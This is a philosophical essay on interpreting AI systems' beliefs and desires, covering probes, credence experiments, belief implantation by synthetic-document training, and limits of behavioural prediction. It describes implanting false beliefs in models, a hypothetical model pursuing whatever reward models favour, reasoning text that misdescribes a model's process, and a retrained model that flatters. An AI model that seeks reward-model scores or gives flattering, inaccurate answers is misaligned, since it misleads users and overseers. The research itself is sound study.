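Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about Karl, which nobody could ever collect. Chalmers thinks we are better placed with an AI system, because we can know nearly all the computational facts about it. His computational version of radical interpretation starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. It aims to produce a "thought log", a running record of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

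Such a log has to contain more than concepts. If a model's concepts of killing and humans are both active, it may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. If it represents a war, it may expect the war or want it.

Existing methods are much better at finding beliefs than desires. To train a probe, researchers need examples where they know the right answer. They can check whether a key is in a chest in a small simulated world, but they have no list of a model's real desires to check a probe against. Sparse auto-encoders separate activations into millions of features. When researchers amplify a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talks obsessively about the bridge. But this method doesn't yet show how concepts combine into propositions, or which propositions the model wants to be true. Some models also write out their reasoning, including their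 goals, but Chalmers warns that these texts often misdescribe the process that produced the answer. So after a model revises its world model, researchers might detect that it has begun to distinguish energy from entropy well before they can tell which of them it wants.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that there may be no unique record to recover. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy all the constraints on interpretation, the contents of the log will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

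The computational facts do not answer this objection by themselves. Lewis's physical facts already included them, so if two interpretations are equally good given all the physical facts, adding the computational facts will not separate them. Chalmers may do better by adding a principle about information, according to which a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. Like Stalnaker's appeal to causes, this principle gives us a reason to say that the Othello model represents the actual board and not some contrived alternative.

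A thought log could also record only that the heat-storing machine desired heat, without specifying energy or entropy. If there was no fact about which it wanted before its revision, the log would be complete.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models act as if they had definite credences. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how probable something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

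Twelve of the decision prompts also stated what was at stake. If failing to screen a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one, screening has the lower expected cost when the probability of disease is above

$t = \dfrac{1}{r+1}$

For r = 4, this threshold is 20%. A matching prompt told the model to screen if the probability was at least 20%, and another offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. Someone who cared only about expected points or costs would treat all three prompts alike.

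Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. They required the probability of a "yes" decision to rise with z in a simple way:

$\ln\dfrac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\dfrac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$

They estimated α and β for each decision prompt from one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

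For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency.

This is good evidence that strong models have something that works like a credence, at least for yes-or-no questions of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about what they want, because the prompts specified how bad each error was. Suppose a model is told that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, and it screens patients whose chance of disease is at least 20%. It may be disposed only to follow instructions, without caring about patients at all.

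The credences also depend on Smolin and Wilder's assumption that a model's stated probability equals z on average, which fixes the scale of z. Without this assumption, we could double the logarithm of the odds in every case, halve β, and predict exactly the same decisions. A model that seemed to screen patients at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, would now be screening at odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. We would then have to say that it treats a missed case as sixteen times as bad as a needless test, although its prompt specified four times. The principle of charity counts against this interpretation, on which the model misreports its credences and misreads its instructions in exactly matching ways.

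### Cakes at 450 °F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed what models appeared to believe and measured how deep the change went. For example, they tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared three methods. The first was a prompt written to be as convincing as possible. The second was to directly edit the parts of the network associated with the fact. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, from a world where the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

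They gave the resulting models tasks that depended only indirectly on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also challenged the models. In one test, they told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

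Direct editing worked badly. Prompted models used the false claim in their tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on the documents also used it and mostly defended it. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made little difference. Training was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

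The challenges help separate beliefs from desires. A prompted model that sets the oven to 450 °F might believe this is the usual temperature. Or it might believe the usual temperature is 350 °F and want to go along with its prompt. Both interpretations explain the oven code, but the second better explains why the model gives up the claim so easily when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge using the models' internal states, then applied it to the implanted claims. This is close to Lewis's method of interpreting an unusual case by the role that a state usually plays. The probe mostly classified the false claims as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training, so it didn't detect the difference that the challenges revealed. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they looked for any pattern that separated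 implanted falsehoods from truths, and found one for most of the claims but not for the most plausible ones implanted by training.

They warn that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The stricter probe responded partly to signs that a situation was hypothetical and partly to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise.

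The gravity model is hard to interpret because no single credence in the inverse cube law explains both its calculations and its criticism. Chalmers suggests treating such unstable answers as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but may believe different things in different contexts.

Slocum and colleagues tested factual beliefs, not desires. When the trained model sets the oven to 450 °F, the easiest explanation is that it still wants to write a good program but has a new belief about what a good program would do. This is like the woman who stays at home because she has heard that the café is shut. If training had instead given the model a liking for the number 450, that would not explain why it also changes its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how heat affects ovens.

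The cake example isn't a world-model revision either, because the model already represented cakes, ovens and temperatures and only had to shift its credence from one temperature to another. Even the inverse cube law relates familiar quantities, force and distance. To put a model in the position of the heat-storing machine, researchers could train it to pursue one thing, implant a theory that divides that thing into two, and then make it choose between them.

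### Models that believe they are worthless

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) bears more directly on desire, because it describes models whose beliefs about themselves changed. Models trained to think themselves worthless were less likely to express their own needs than models trained to think themselves worthy, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of results and by 6.9 points for Gemma-4-E4B. Two other pairs of negative and positive beliefs had smaller effects, of 3.9 to 7.9 points in the four sets and 0.6 and 1.7 points for Gemma.

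Negative and positive beliefs had different effects on the models' confidence and on whether they gave up on hard problems, whatever the beliefs were about. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often. The models still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests in all conditions.

A model that states fewer needs may want the same things as before but think its needs don't matter. It may instead want less, or it may want nothing and have only learned to write like a person who feels worthless. We could start to separate the first two explanations by convincing it that its needs count as much as anybody's. If it then stated as many needs as the other models, we would have reason to think its basic desires had stayed the same. The steady refusals are weaker evidence of this, because a model could keep a habit of refusing while much else about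 it changed.

### Rewarding half of a list

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Suppose developers train a language model on documents saying that reward models give higher scores to recipes with weights in grams, letters that end with a proverb, poems that mention birds, and code with long variable names. They then reward the language model for using grams and proverbs, but never for mentioning birds or using long variable names.

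If the model nevertheless begins to put birds in its poems, we might say that it wants whatever reward models favour. Its desire for birds would then derive from this basic desire and what it read. Or it might want the four features for their own sake, because rewarding two of them strengthened its tendency to produce everything on the list. If it leaves the birds out, we might conclude that it wants only grams and proverbs. But it may instead want what reward models favour and doubt what the documents said about birds.

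We have some reason to prefer the description "whatever reward models favour" because it is shorter than a list of four features. Changing the model's beliefs again is a better way to decide. The table shows what the model should then do with its next poem if it wants the features themselves, wants to write what reward models favour, or wants a high score.

| What the model comes to believe | Wants the listed features | Wants to write what reward models favour | Wants a high score |
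|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models now take points off for birds, and one will score this poem | Includes birds | Leaves birds out | Leaves birds out |
| Reward models still favour birds, but none will score this poem | Includes birds | Includes birds | Has no reason to include birds |

Developers can therefore test what a model desires by implanting beliefs in it and observing what it does. This shows them some of what Lewis's interpreter already knows about how an agent would act after different evidence. The test works only if the training changes the model's beliefs without changing its basic desires.

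The same model could also undergo a world-model revision if it learned that companies use different reward models, some of which favour birds while others penalise them. "Whatever reward models favour" would then no longer determine what it should write. It might turn out to care only about the reward model that trained it, or about the one most likely to score the poem. There might also have been no fact, before the revision, about which one it cared about.

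### What behaviour leaves unpredictable

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an observer who has seen an agent in only some situations can predict about its behaviour when the environment changes. They suppose that the agent has a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and what would happen if an outside intervention fixed a variable. They assume that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to this model, and that the observer can measure that utility. They also assume grounding, which means that the agent is right about the effects of its options in the original environment.

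In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each one works for ordinary patients. It must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two causal models make the same predictions about everything the system has observed but different predictions about these new patients. The models' equations give the following chances of a good outcome.

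| | Ordinary patients, both models | Second drug, first model | Second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system chooses treatment 1 for ordinary patients with either model. With the second drug, it chooses treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. An observer who has only watched it treat ordinary patients can't predict what it will choose with the second drug.

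Their first theorem states when an observer can rule an option out. In the simple case where outcomes are either good or bad and the agent has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out option b if and only if some other option a satisfies

$P_a(z, \text{good}) + P_b(z, \text{bad}) > 1$

Here z is the blood pressure that the drug will impose, and P_a(z, good) is the proportion of ordinary patients given a who had that blood pressure and a good outcome. Fixing blood pressure at z makes no difference to patients who would have had it anyway. The agent might believe anything about the other patients, including that a would fail for all of them and b would succeed. Option a is certain to look better to the agent only if it does better than b even on that assumption, and the inequality expresses this condition. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out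 treatment 0 and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so the observer can't rule out either. The full theorem also covers graded outcomes and agents that know more about the case.

Bellot and colleagues show that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any option.

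All these results assume that we know what the agent wants. The medical system might have learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the intended measure. If we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't predict from its behaviour what it will choose in the new environment. If we know that the system counts a good outcome as good at least 90% of the time, Bellot and colleagues can again set limits, but wider ones. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, as the system evaluates it, falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

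The medical system has one causal model or the other, so this is a case of ignorance rather than indeterminacy. Lewis's interpreter could tell which model it has, because the interpreter would know what the system would do for patients on the second drug. The theorem also assumes that the same variables describe the old and new environments, so it does not cover an agent that has begun to represent new kinds of things.

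### Which agent, and which kind?

One set of weights can run many conversations at once, each containing different evidence. Smolin and Wilder mention proposals that the believer is the model itself, a single conversation, or a persona (a character the model adopts). They tested how much separate conversations have in common. They gave two models 30 cases from each area and had each model write five different pieces of reasoning about every case, without asking for a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning.

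About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which reasoning came before them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict what the model would do after a different piece, but less well than answers given after that same piece. So conversations with the same weights have much in common, but each also has some credences of its own.

We could fit this into Lewis's theory by saying that an AI system's weights supply the starting credences P and the utilities U, and each conversation supplies its own evidence. But the system's own reasoning is not new evidence about a patient's kidneys. Lewis's simplified model ignores the limits of people's logical ability, so it cannot represent an agent that changes its mind just by thinking.

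The choice of agent matters more for desires than for beliefs. If a user asks a chatbot to play a villain, we can say that the villain wants to rob a bank, or that the underlying model wants to play the part well. *Training language models on first-person reactions* gives some support to treating the underlying model as the agent, since the beliefs it describes persisted when the models took on different roles. This doesn't show that basic desires persist too.

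If the agent is a single conversation, retraining can't be evidence for it, because the conversation does not continue in the new weights. The retrained model starts new conversations, and the full principle of fit doesn't connect their desires to those of the old ones. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models still learn from what they read during a conversation, even if they forget it afterwards. They add that, on Helton's view, a model might have beliefs that are active in a conversation but none stored in its weights.

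If the agent is the set of weights, training on documents looks more like reading. Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims were harder to implant, and that varied documents changed models more thoroughly than paraphrases of one text. Evidence affects people in similar ways. But the training also worked on models that knew about the technique, and telling a model that it had been trained on something false only slightly weakened its belief. A reader who found out that somebody had made up her textbooks to mislead her should reconsider what she learned from them much more than that. In this respect the training seems closer to rebuilding. Direct editing is more clearly rebuilding, and so is rewarding a model for mentioning birds, since the reward gives it no information about birds.

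Developers could test this by showing the original model some of the same documents in a conversation. If it accepted their claims and then made the same choices as the retrained model, including choices that reveal what it wants, we would have some reason to use the retrained model as a guide to the original's desires. If the two chose differently, retraining might have changed more than beliefs, and the retrained model's choices would be evidence mainly about that model.

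Lewis's theory also needs a kind, meaning a group in which we can say what effects a state typically has. Copies of the same weights are all alike, so we can't learn which effects are typical by comparing them, unless they have had different conversations. We could use a broader kind that includes earlier versions of the model. Suppose a state led the model to give accurate answers before retraining and flattering ones afterwards. If most members of the kind are original copies, the state is still a desire for accuracy that now has abnormal effects, like the register in a faulty calculator. If the kind contains only retrained copies, the state is a desire to flatter. We shouldn't settle this by counting running copies, since the developer could then change what the model wants by switching some of them off.
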